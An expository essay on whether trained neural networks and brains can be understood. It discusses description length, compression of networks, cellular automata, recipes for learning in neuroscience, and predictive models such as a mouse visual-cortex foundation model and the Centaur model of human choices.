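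What a brain has before it learns anything comes largely from the genome, which holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Lillicrap and Kording add that much of this is redundant or does not code for proteins, and that most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably carry no information specific to the brain. A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each and can't list them. Brains must therefore develop by general rules, which Lillicrap and Kording hope scientists can understand. The 750-megabyte limit shows that the brain's recipe is much shorter than a list of its connections, but that limit is far more than anyone can hold in mind, so the recipe could still be too long for a person to understand.

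Many neuroscientists hope for a description somewhere between the recipe and the full list of connections. Physicists have one for a gas. They can make accurate predictions from its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, and a collision soon wipes out the effects of earlier ones. But each neuron may be unique, and may still be affected by something that happened soon after the animal's birth. They accept that a rough intermediate model could be useful, for instance to predict eye movements, but argue that it could not do what a brain does when the task depends on a world that nobody can describe briefly.

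This last point depends on a very demanding idea of explanation. A printed dictionary contains thousands of arbitrary facts that no one could compress into a page, but anyone can explain in a sentence how it works: the words are in alphabetical order, each with its meaning beside it. Someone who knows only this understands the dictionary, even though they can't define "balloon". If what a network has learned is organised in a similarly regular way, people could understand the organisation without learning the contents. Lillicrap and Kording leave room for this when they say that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They would want engineers to be able to use it to write a good image-recognition network without training one. Nobody had such a language for large networks when they wrote, though researchers have since explained some small trained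 networks in full.

### Measuring a description

Arguments about compactness are easier to judge with numbers. Description length, the number of bits that Wilkenfeld counts, depends on the language of the description, so anyone comparing lengths has to fix the language first. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition of the shortest possible description, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity:

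*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *x* is the string of bits to describe, *U* is a fixed type of computer, *p* is a program that makes it output *x* and stop, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the length of every shortest description by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. For example, a hundred lines of code are enough to define a neural network because they call on a far longer software library.

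The network known as AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, shows why it matters what one counts. It has about 60 million weights, and a computer normally stores each in 32 bits:

60,000,000 × 32 bits = 1.92 billion bits = 240 megabytes

A hundred lines of code with 40 characters each take up 4 kilobytes, which is 60,000 times less. But no one could get AlexNet's weights from the code alone, because the same code produces a different network when it runs on different pictures. They would also need the 1.2 million training photographs. At 256 by 256 pixels and three bytes a pixel, those come to

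1,200,000 × 256 × 256 × 3 bytes ≈ 236 gigabytes

This is about a thousand times as much as the weights. If someone compressed the photographs to a tenth of this size, they would still take up nearly a hundred times as much space as the weights. So the code is short but doesn't determine the network, and the code plus the data determines the network but is much longer than the weights. (It also takes a few extra bytes to fix the random starting weights and the order of the pictures.)

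The recipe is compact only for someone who already has the data. If two people both have the photographs, one can describe the network to the other by sending the code and the labels. Each label is one of 1,000 categories and takes about 10 bits, so all the labels fit into 1.5 megabytes. Mathematicians write *K*(*x*|*y*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*, which can be much smaller than *K*(*x*), the length without *y*. Lillicrap and Kording use this kind of count when they say that papers on networks offer "pointers" to their data. This is a reasonable way to describe a brain too, since scientists live in the same world as the people they study. However, Lillicrap and Kording admit that someone who looked through all the training images would not understand them as a whole. A person with the recipe and the data therefore has everything that determines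 the network, but can understand only the recipe as a whole.

### Compression since 2019

Lillicrap and Kording also wrote that engineers could not readily compress a network that classifies the ImageNet photographs to fewer than about 100,000 weights. A list of that many weights would fill a 200-page book at 500 numbers a page. The limit applied to the techniques of 2019, such as distillation, in which engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Such techniques preserve what a network can do but not its weights. Their references include SqueezeNet, a different network from 2016 that was about as accurate as AlexNet and fitted into less than half a megabyte. Lillicrap and Kording stressed that people could not understand even the compressed networks.

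Researchers can now estimate how much information training puts into a network, which may be much less than its weights could hold. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, imagine a sender who wants to give a receiver a copy of one network, the student. Both start with the same untrained student and the same random number generator, so they can both make it produce the same numbered list of samples of text. The sender also has a teacher, usually a second network that is training on real text. At each step the sender uses the teacher to choose a sample from the list, following a procedure that makes the chosen samples look like the teacher's own writing. The sender transmits only the sample's number, and both people train their copies of the student on it. At the end, the receiver has exactly the same student as the sender without ever having had the teacher or the real text.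 The message costs about

KL(*Q*₁‖*P*₁) + KL(*Q*₂‖*P*₂) + … + KL(*Q*ₙ‖*P*ₙ) bits

*P* is the student's probability distribution over texts at a given step, *Q* is the teacher's, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much they differ. The divergence at a step is close to zero if the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's. The total across steps does not depend directly on how many weights the student has or how much random detail the data contains.

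For language models with the usual ratio of training data to weights, the method needed about one bit per weight, while the best methods that store the weights less precisely get down to about four without much loss. Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried an older method, which uses the network's own predictions to compress the real training data, then sends it. For networks with 100 million weights, this took more space than the uncompressed weights, so the arithmetic for AlexNet is not peculiar to photographs.

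The new method gives the receiver a perfect copy of the student, but the student is only an approximate copy of the teacher, and nobody can measure a finished network this way without training a new one. Choosing the samples would also take so long that Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the messages instead of producing them. A simpler estimate counts the extra bits that a network's predictions require while it is still learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, on average, this total is at least the description length of the trained weights, if the sender and receiver already know the training procedure and the inputs. A researcher can therefore use the record of a training run to put an upper limit on how much the network learned.

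These results weaken one part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument. The world may be incompressible, but networks don't store most of it. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the part of a typical dataset that a network can learn is orders of magnitude smaller than the part it can't predict, such as the exact position of every leaf behind a cat. The learnable part is still enormous by human standards. At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes 125 megabytes to describe, about as much as 200 novels. People couldn't learn much by reading that description, because it is a list of the numbers of the chosen samples. Even a description a thousand times shorter might not help them understand the network, so description length is at best a rough guide to whether something has an explanation people can follow.

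Lillicrap and Kording suggested that if trained networks are impossible to understand, researchers might look for a way to prove it. They can't do this by proving that a network's weights have no short description, because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that Finzi and colleagues cite. For any given system of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which no one can use those axioms to prove that a particular string is that complex. This limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but mathematicians can't prove this of any particular one. A proof that networks can't be understood would have to concern something narrower, such as descriptions that a person could use in a reasonable time.

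### Short rules with unpredictable results

A person who has a short description of a system may still be unable to work out what the system will do. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

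Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's old value. It is easy to work out what the row will look like after a thousand steps. The whole pattern will have moved a thousand places to the right, and since a thousand is even, the reversals will have cancelled out. Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's old value, and reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. Starting with a single 1 among zeros, the first five rows are

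```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Anyone can work out the next row of rule 30 with a pencil. But although rule 30 takes no more bits to write down than rule 15, there is no obvious way to reach its thousandth row without working out all the rows before it.

Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random start. The networks quickly learned rule 15 but made no progress with rule 30. They kept improving slowly on a third, rule 54, because only some of its patterns are regular enough to learn. All three rules have the same description length, so a rule's length doesn't show how well someone can predict its results.

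Perfect play in Go also has a very short description, because the rule about won and lost positions that settles draughts applies to Go, but no computer could finish the calculation for a full-size board. Lillicrap and Kording's claim about Go is therefore plausible only for descriptions that someone could use to play. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. It used no records of human games, so only its short code, the rules of the game and random choices determined its weights. A complete description of the trained network can therefore be very short, but nobody understands its style of play from that description. AlphaZero's weights are hard to understand because of the amount of computation between the rules and the weights, not because of arbitrary facts like those about balloons.

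To measure what someone can learn with limited computation, Finzi and colleagues look for the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + the average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

among all programs that finish within a given time. *X* is the data, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using *P*'s predictions. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, and the second term its time-bounded entropy. For rule 30 over many steps, almost everything falls into the second term, as if the cells were random. With unlimited time, the best program would simply apply the rule, and for someone who knew the starting row, nothing about the result would be random.

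Engineers who know a training recipe are in a similar position. They can anticipate some of its consequences without running it. For example, they know that learning will stall if the error signals become tiny on their way back through the layers, and they can change the architecture to prevent this. The recipe is therefore partly intelligible to them in de Regt's sense. But they can't use it to predict that the finished network will call a certain fox a cat. Usually, the only known way to find out is to train the network and show it the fox.

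### The recipe in neuroscience

Kording had been moving towards this view for some time. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) noted that neuroscientists studied the details of neural codes and circuits, while machine-learning researchers mostly chose a cost function (also called a loss function) and let training find the details. They suggested that the brain also minimises cost functions, which differ between brain regions and change as a person grows up.

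Lillicrap and Kording thought neuroscientists could keep most of their methods but apply them to different questions. People who map connectomes could study large-scale anatomy and recurring patterns of wiring, which are probably genetic, instead of which neuron connects to which. People who switch neurons on and off with light could interfere with the signals that control learning. People who record from neurons could ask which loss function and architecture would have produced the activity they see. Lillicrap and Kording also argued that knowing the recipe is more useful in practice. Someone who is given a trained network but doesn't know how it learned can use it for its existing task, but will have little idea how to change it for another.

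Later in 2019, Lillicrap and Kording joined thirty other researchers, including Lindsay, to make this case to neuroscientists in general. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argue that designers of artificial networks specify their objective functions, learning rules and architectures, and that neuroscientists would progress faster if they paid more attention to the same three things in the brain. (An objective function sets the goal of learning, as a loss function does.) Zenke Lab, a co-author's laboratory, describes this in *Perspective* (2019) as a new way to look for the computational principles of neural circuits. Training data is not one of the three, although it is the source of most of what a network learns.

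*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists test a proposed recipe. They train a network with a certain architecture, objective and learning rule, then compare its behaviour and internal activity with those of people or animals. The architecture matters because there are so many possible wiring patterns. If each of eight units may or may not send a connection to every unit, including itself, there are 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 quintillion. If a network fails a comparison, Doerig and colleagues would change the recipe and keep the general approach. For example, tiny changes to an image that hardly affect people can make a network misclassify it, which they take as a sign that the network lacks some mechanism people have.

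A critic could object that scientists will never have to give up the approach if they can always change the recipe. Doerig and colleagues answer with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists should judge a research programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be right, and they believe this one does.

A harder problem is that different recipes can pass the same test. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual activity almost equally well. Neuroscientists therefore can't tell from recordings of this activity alone which recipe the brain follows. They might do better by recording how activity changes while an animal learns, because two learning rules can produce similar results through different intermediate changes.

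### Finding a recipe that nobody wrote

Adam Marblestone, the first author of the 2016 paper, now runs Convergent Research, a non-profit whose projects include making connectomes cheaper to produce. In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, why even a perfect map of the brain would help. Patel said that people already have every weight of an artificial network but can explain only very basic things about it. Marblestone partly disagreed. He thought people do have a description of what a large language model is doing, because they know its architecture, learning rule, starting weights and training data. Patel answered that people know these things because they built the model, and that no one worked them out from the weights. A connectome is like the weights, so it might not reveal the recipe either.

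Marblestone cited Lillicrap and Kording and added examples of his own. He said that someone could train a network to compute the digits of pi, predict stock prices or run a cellular automaton, and nobody would ever fully capture what was going on inside it. Stock prices support this argument best, because they depend on countless facts about the world. The other two examples seem to count against it. A network that computes the digits of pi must use some method, and that method might fit on a page. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a network learned to apply eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton, perfectly, and they wrote a short program to show how a network of that type could do it. If the trained network works like their program, people can understand its mechanism completely and still be unable to guess its next output.

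Marblestone conceded part of Patel's objection, saying that a connectome won't give scientists the learning algorithm if they start with no ideas about the recipe. But if they have a list of possible recipes from AI research, they can use the connectome to rule some out. They could check whether the wiring would allow a particular learning rule, or whether the front of the brain connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones. Counting cell types also helps. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, has more types than the cortex, which suggests that more of its structure is innate. Marblestone thought a connectome would answer many such questions at once, whereas separate experiments would take a very long time.

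His favourite theory, from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, shows how a recipe might serve as an explanation. Suppose the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an innate circuit that makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another region, perhaps part of the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. It receives input from the cortex, where the person has learned what spiders are and what the word "spider" means. Eventually the sentence "there's a spider on your back" alone sets off the prediction, and the person shudders, although evolution could not have prepared them for English. The account is speculative, as Marblestone says. If it is right, it explains the shudder without identifying which cells in the cortex represent spiders, and those cells may well differ from person to person.

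The theory also makes the brain's recipe look longer. Machine-learning researchers usually choose a simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many complicated ones, for different brain areas and stages of development, and compares them to "a lot of Python code". If so, the recipe is still much shorter than a list of connections, but it may not fit on a few pages, and neuroscientists have to discover it from the outside. Patel's objection is therefore serious, because people who say they understand artificial networks through their recipes already have those recipes, and no one has the brain's. Researchers could find out how much this matters by giving a team a trained network without its code and asking them to work out how it learned.

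### What a recipe leaves out

Other critics say that even the person who wrote the code doesn't understand the network. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, an informal reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that compactness isn't the reason people understand code. If a network had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better. They can follow a program at every level and say what a mistake in it will do. They often can't say what a poor choice of architecture will do, so they look for a better one by trial and error. Ierusalem and Senin would accept that someone understands networks if, on hearing that the best network for a task has 100 layers, they could correctly answer that one with 101 would be better. This test is far stricter than those used in most subjects, but engineers' reliance on trial and error is good evidence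 that they understand the recipe less well than the code that expresses it.

In a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni complained of the opposite mistake. He was surprised that so many researchers say they hardly understand what networks learn, when they plainly know an enormous amount about them. He was also troubled, because if they are right, there is little reason to expect they will ever do better. He only partly opposes the recipe view, since he too thought the most productive research might set aside what a network represents and study its architecture and algorithms. But his complaint applies to Lillicrap and Kording's strongest statements. If understanding comes in degrees, as Khalifa holds, then someone who knows that a network detects edges first and combines them into shapes later partly understands the trained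 network, though not well enough to build one by hand.

Lindsay co-authored the 2019 paper, but in 2020 she argued that trained networks have descriptions shorter than their weights. Only certain sets of weights work well, and researchers might discover what those sets have in common. Engineers can often remove most of a network's weights without making it noticeably worse, and in some networks researchers have predicted 95% of the weights from the other 5%. She also wondered whether an explanation of vision could use a summary of the statistics of natural images instead of the images. Five per cent of AlexNet's weights would still be 3 million numbers, so the findings about weights show that a network's description can be shortened, but not that it can be made short. Neuroscientists have since made models of visual cortex thousands of times smaller, which is stronger evidence for her view.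 Lillicrap and Kording also accepted that brains might be easier to describe than artificial networks, for instance if they are strongly modular or so noisy that fine details can't matter.

A recipe alone can't explain why a particular network made a particular mistake. Suppose an engineer trains two networks with the same code and photographs but different random starting weights. They are about equally accurate, but only the first labels a certain fox a cat. The recipe and the data can't explain this difference because they are the same for both networks. The engineer could rerun the first network's training from the same starting weights and get the same mistake. That would be an explanation in Hempel's sense, but it would have far too many steps for a person to follow. If both networks often confused foxes with cats, the recipe and the data could be a good explanation. For example, the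 training photographs might have included very few foxes.

The same limit applies to people. A theory of how the brain learns language might explain why children make certain mistakes with verbs and why adults find a second language harder to learn. But when a surgeon removes a tumour near the language areas of one patient's brain, the surgeon can't use the theory to tell which tissue that patient needs for speech. Surgeons often find out by waking the patient during the operation and stimulating the surface of the brain while the patient names pictures.

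## Is a model that predicts or copies the brain a form of understanding?

A surgeon who had an accurate model of a patient's brain could try each cut on the model first, without needing a theory of how the patient learned to speak. Nobody has such a model, but researchers have trained large networks to predict what neurons and people will do, and have begun to simulate small brains from maps of their wiring. A model that predicts well gives its users predictive understanding by definition. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it gives users any further understanding, and whether users need it.

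### The case for prediction

In 2025 The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* urged neuroscientists to stop looking for simple models of their data. The "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 blog post by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He observed that general AI methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods people design for one problem. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to give up on simple ways of thinking about them.

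The essay applies this lesson to recordings of the brain. A neuron's activity is noisy and depends on what the animal is doing and what it has learned, and no laboratory can control everything that affects it. A model that fits one carefully controlled experiment will therefore probably fail in the next. The essay proposes pooling recordings from many animals, tasks and species, and training very large networks on all of them.

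The essay's main example of success is protein folding. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, which earlier methods had done badly, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold's developers could train it on well over 100,000 known structures from one public archive, and most proteins fold into much the same shape every time. A neuron, by contrast, may respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and many recordings are never shared outside the laboratory that made them. The essay acknowledges that the data are scattered, and calls for shared archives, pooled computers and professional engineers.

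There is also a practical argument for valuing prediction over explanation. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, imagines choosing between a model that explains why people get dementia and one that predicts who will get it, and takes the second. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026) defends understanding but concedes a similar point about public funding. The main American science agencies spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts endowment, and taxpayers presumably don't pay that much for scientists to enjoy understanding things. If predictions led to treatments that stopped seizures, most people would be satisfied. Gessell's choice is harder than it looks, though, because doctors also want to know what to change, and a model can predict a disease from an early sign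 that doesn't cause it.

### Building and scoring a predictive model

Researchers build these models in two main ways, according to *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex*. In the task-driven approach, they take a network already trained for another task, such as naming the objects in photographs, and use the activity of its units to predict the activity of neurons. In the data-driven approach, they train the whole network on pairs of stimuli and recorded responses. Either way, they test the model on stimuli left out of the training.

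No model can predict a noisy neuron perfectly, so researchers show the animal each test image several times. Differences between responses to the same image count as noise, and the rest of the variance is explainable. A common score is the fraction of explainable variance that the model explains:

1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise. A model with a mean squared error of 7 explains only 30% of the total variance, but 1 − (7 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 75%, of the variance that isn't noise. Anyone who says that a model explains three-quarters of a neuron's behaviour therefore has to mention the noise. Researchers may also leave out unreliable neurons. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice, showed 500 test images ten times each, and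 analysed the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably.

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Each mouse watched videos while free to walk on a treadmill, and a microscope detected a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

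The team's network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to calculate how the screen looks from the mouse's position. Another turns running speed and pupil size into a signal about the mouse's state. The core, which does most of the computation, combines these signals with the video and produces a large set of visual features. The readout gives each neuron a location in the image and 512 weights, and predicts its activity from a weighted sum of the features at that location.

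Wang and colleagues trained one core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of video and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise would allow. Models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour of recordings before the typical neuron's score passed 0.65 in every mouse, while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour. Squaring this kind of correlation gives roughly the fraction of explainable variance that a model explains, so 0.65 corresponds to only about 42%. That is still good for this field. The team's network scored 25% to 46% higher than the previous best model when trained on the same data.

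The model also predicted responses to flashing dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise, although its training had included only natural videos. The team used it to estimate which orientation each neuron prefers, then compared the estimates with the preferences measured in the real neurons. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, the median difference was 4 degrees. Predictive understanding includes being able to predict responses under new conditions, so these tests are better evidence of it than a high score on more natural videos would be.

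The most surprising result is that the model's weights partly predict a neuron's visual area and cell type. In a project called MICrONS, scientists recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced the same tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings and gave each neuron's 512 weights to a simple classifier. The classifier picked the right visual area out of four 68% of the time (chance is 25%) and the right cell type out of eleven 32% of the time (chance is 9%). The model had received no anatomical data, so the weights must reflect real differences between the cells.

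Other teams have built similar models of the human brain. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* describes TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans of 720 people as they watch films, listen to podcasts and read. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* (2026) notes that models of neural activity can partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks. This suggests that neural activity follows rules a machine can learn, but people may not be able to understand them.

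### A model of human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a network called Centaur to predict human behaviour. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, kept those weights fixed, and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained the new weights for about five days on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The text for each participant included the instructions and everything that person had seen and chosen so far, but they trained Centaur to predict only the choices.

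A model's score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the choice a person actually made, so a lower score is better. On participants held out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44 and psychologists' models of the various tasks scored 0.56. Centaur therefore typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 64% (*e*^−0.44), and the psychologists' models about 57% (*e*^−0.56). This is a modest improvement, but Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, and each of those models covers only a narrow range of tasks.

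Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It still predicted choices well when they changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. It also did better than the original Llama on logic questions, although its training data included no studies of logical reasoning. When Centaur played a gambling task by itself, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

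Critics tested Centaur on things that people do badly. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a Science news story reposted by Kritik Bakis, Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven. He also said that his team could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. The memory test is more damaging, because Binz and colleagues had claimed that Centaur could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, which includes recalling digits. The response time a language model gives when prompted is weak evidence of how it predicts choices.

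Researchers at Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur was picking up statistical patterns in the data without using the instructions. According to SciTechDaily's *Did scientists overestimate AI's ability to think like humans?*, they replaced the description of a task with the sentence "Please choose option A". Almost anyone who read this would choose A, so a good model of people should predict A every time, but Centaur did not. Testing Centaur on participants left out of its training can't reveal this problem, because the data from everyone who did the same experiment contain the same patterns. The tests on new experiments guard against it better, though patterns such as people's tendency to repeat a choice could carry over to them.

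*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more basic objection, which would apply even if Centaur passed every test. Centaur doesn't specify a mechanism of cognition, and a similar network could probably learn to predict any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. *Not Even Wrong* therefore describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise criticises the idea that Centaur is a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they say the next step is to translate the model into such a theory.

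### Does better prediction cost understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argued that some of neuroscience's models have become harder to understand as they have become more accurate. Her first case is the software that reads signals from the motor cortex so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a method from 1986 which assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires at a rate of

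baseline + *k* cos(angle between the intended and preferred directions)

The computer finds the intended movement by adding up arrows, one for each neuron. Each arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction, and its length is the neuron's firing rate above baseline. If a "down" neuron fires at 20 impulses a second above baseline and a "left" neuron at 10, the cursor moves about 27 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see that more firing from the "left" neuron would turn the movement further left. The method is wrong about the brain, because many neurons don't follow the cosine rule and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread. Newer decoders use recurrent networks, which move the cursor faster and more accurately, but their makers have to run them to find out how a change in firing would change the movement.

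Chirimuuta found the same trend in vision. Early models added up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's receptive field, the patch of the scene it responds to. They worked for dots and bars but failed for photographs and films. Convolutional networks do much better. One trained only on flickering visual noise predicted fairly well how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. But the function it learned is spread across its weights, and nobody can read it from them.

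Chirimuuta judged the models by de Regt's test of intelligibility. She also quoted de Regt and Dieks's remark that a perfect oracle would not be a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how its predictions come about. The old models pass the test because they are close to linear, have explicit assumptions, suggest a wiring diagram, and use equations that anyone can inspect. She thought better tools for looking inside networks would not make them as intelligible. Even if someone wrote out a network's whole function, the equation would have so many terms that a scientist looking at it would have little sense of what changing one would do.

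She also thought that a network can predict what a neuron would do if the picture were different, but can't explain why the brain computes this function instead of another. The old, simple models could help with that question, because neuroscientists could argue that a function is an efficient way to encode natural images.

Chirimuuta limited her claim to networks that scientists use purely as mathematical instruments, whose units don't stand for neurons. She expected the same trade-off wherever a system is very nonlinear and scientists want to predict it outside the laboratory. Her argument assumes that an accurate model of such a system has to be complicated. Neuroscientists have since made much smaller models of visual cortex, which count against that assumption.

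Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find a short model, which is another reason to doubt that the trade-off is permanent. In one experiment, people saw whether each of four experts had rated each of two products positively, then decided which product was better. Some experts were more reliable than others. The team gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which produced a rule: people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. On AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises a model for each adjustable number, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The team found that in every choice Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

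So the team averaged two rules instead of switching between them. The first rule gives every expert a weight of 1. The second gives them weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ in order of reliability, so the best expert outweighs the other three together. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. B wins by 2 to 1 under the first rule, and A wins by 1 to ⅜ under the second. If the second rule gets two-thirds of the weight in the average, A wins. The averaged model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can work it out by hand. This task had only eight ratings and took place under controlled conditions, where Chirimuuta expects simple models to do well. The method should still be useful elsewhere, because scientists can use a good predictive model to see how much of the behaviour their short explanation misses and where to look for it.

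### Different insides, same predictions

An accurate model may also reach its predictions by a different process from the brain's. Bowers compared Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock even though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. Tarhan, in *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It*, warns that a model with enough parameters could in principle fit the brain well whatever process it used. This happens in practice. In the previous section's comparison of visual models, very different networks predicted brain activity almost equally well.

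Different models can make the same predictions on the data used to test them. Suppose a neuron's response is 2*x*, where *x* is the contrast of a pattern, and that in every video the animal sees, the pattern's speed *y* equals *x*. The models 2*x*, 2*y* and *x* + *y* then make the same predictions, and more videos of the same kind won't distinguish them. A still pattern with a contrast of 1 will, because the models predict responses of 2, 0 and 1.

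*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar problem that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in a network that predicts orbits. They simulated tens of millions of orbits with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, but when they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits in its training, whereas Newton's law also covers falling apples, tides and a rocket on its way to the moon.

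The Transmitter's *Trading places* uses this kind of failure to distinguish causes from correlations. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, improves patients' movement by raising dopamine, and it can also give them headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict who will improve. But if a doctor treats the headaches, the patients' movement won't get worse, and the program's predictions will fail. A causal relation keeps holding when someone intervenes like this. Scientists have to interfere with the parts of a system to find out which relations are causal, and a higher score on recordings can't replace those experiments.

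Tarhan still thinks predictive models can give people some comprehension if scientists compare them carefully. If a network that uses both shape and motion matches brain recordings better than one that uses only shape, the brain probably uses motion too. Scientists can learn this by comparing the two networks, without fully understanding either one.

### Does it matter that the model is opaque?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it models is the main limit on what people can understand with it. She calls this link uncertainty, and thinks the model's complexity and opacity matter much less. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can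 add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. Researchers claimed that another network could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. That network may be equally opaque, but there is much less evidence about what connects the photographs to sexual orientation, so it gives people little understanding of the subject.

Her view helps explain why the mouse model seems a better source of understanding than Centaur, although both are opaque. Wang and colleagues checked their model's description of individual neurons against real neurons and anatomy. Centaur's link to human thought is weaker because it rests mostly on predicting people's choices, and the tests with digits and "option A" suggest that the model reaches some of them differently from how people do. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better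 than the original Llama's does, but that is also a predictive score, which models with different internal workings can share.

Chirimuuta could reply that the visual networks she discusses are strongly linked to real neurons, since they learn directly from neural recordings, but that scientists still can't say what those neurons compute. Both philosophers can be right if they mean different things by understanding. With a well-tested model, scientists can learn which features of the world a neuron or a disease depends on, even when they can't follow how the model works. For intuitive understanding, they need something they can reason about on their own.

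Some neuroscientists want to avoid the problem by defining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain. Chirimuuta rejects this because it changes the meaning of the word. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026) that with an opaque model of the brain, "there's two things we don't understand instead of one thing". This is true at first, but people can investigate the model much more easily than the brain.

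### Copying a whole brain

A model that copied everything in the brain would match its insides, but it would be as hard to grasp as the brain itself. In *The Role of Models in Science* (1945), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about models in general. They wrote that "the best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat", and argued that scientists don't aim for such perfect models because people can't grasp any large part of the world without leaving things out.

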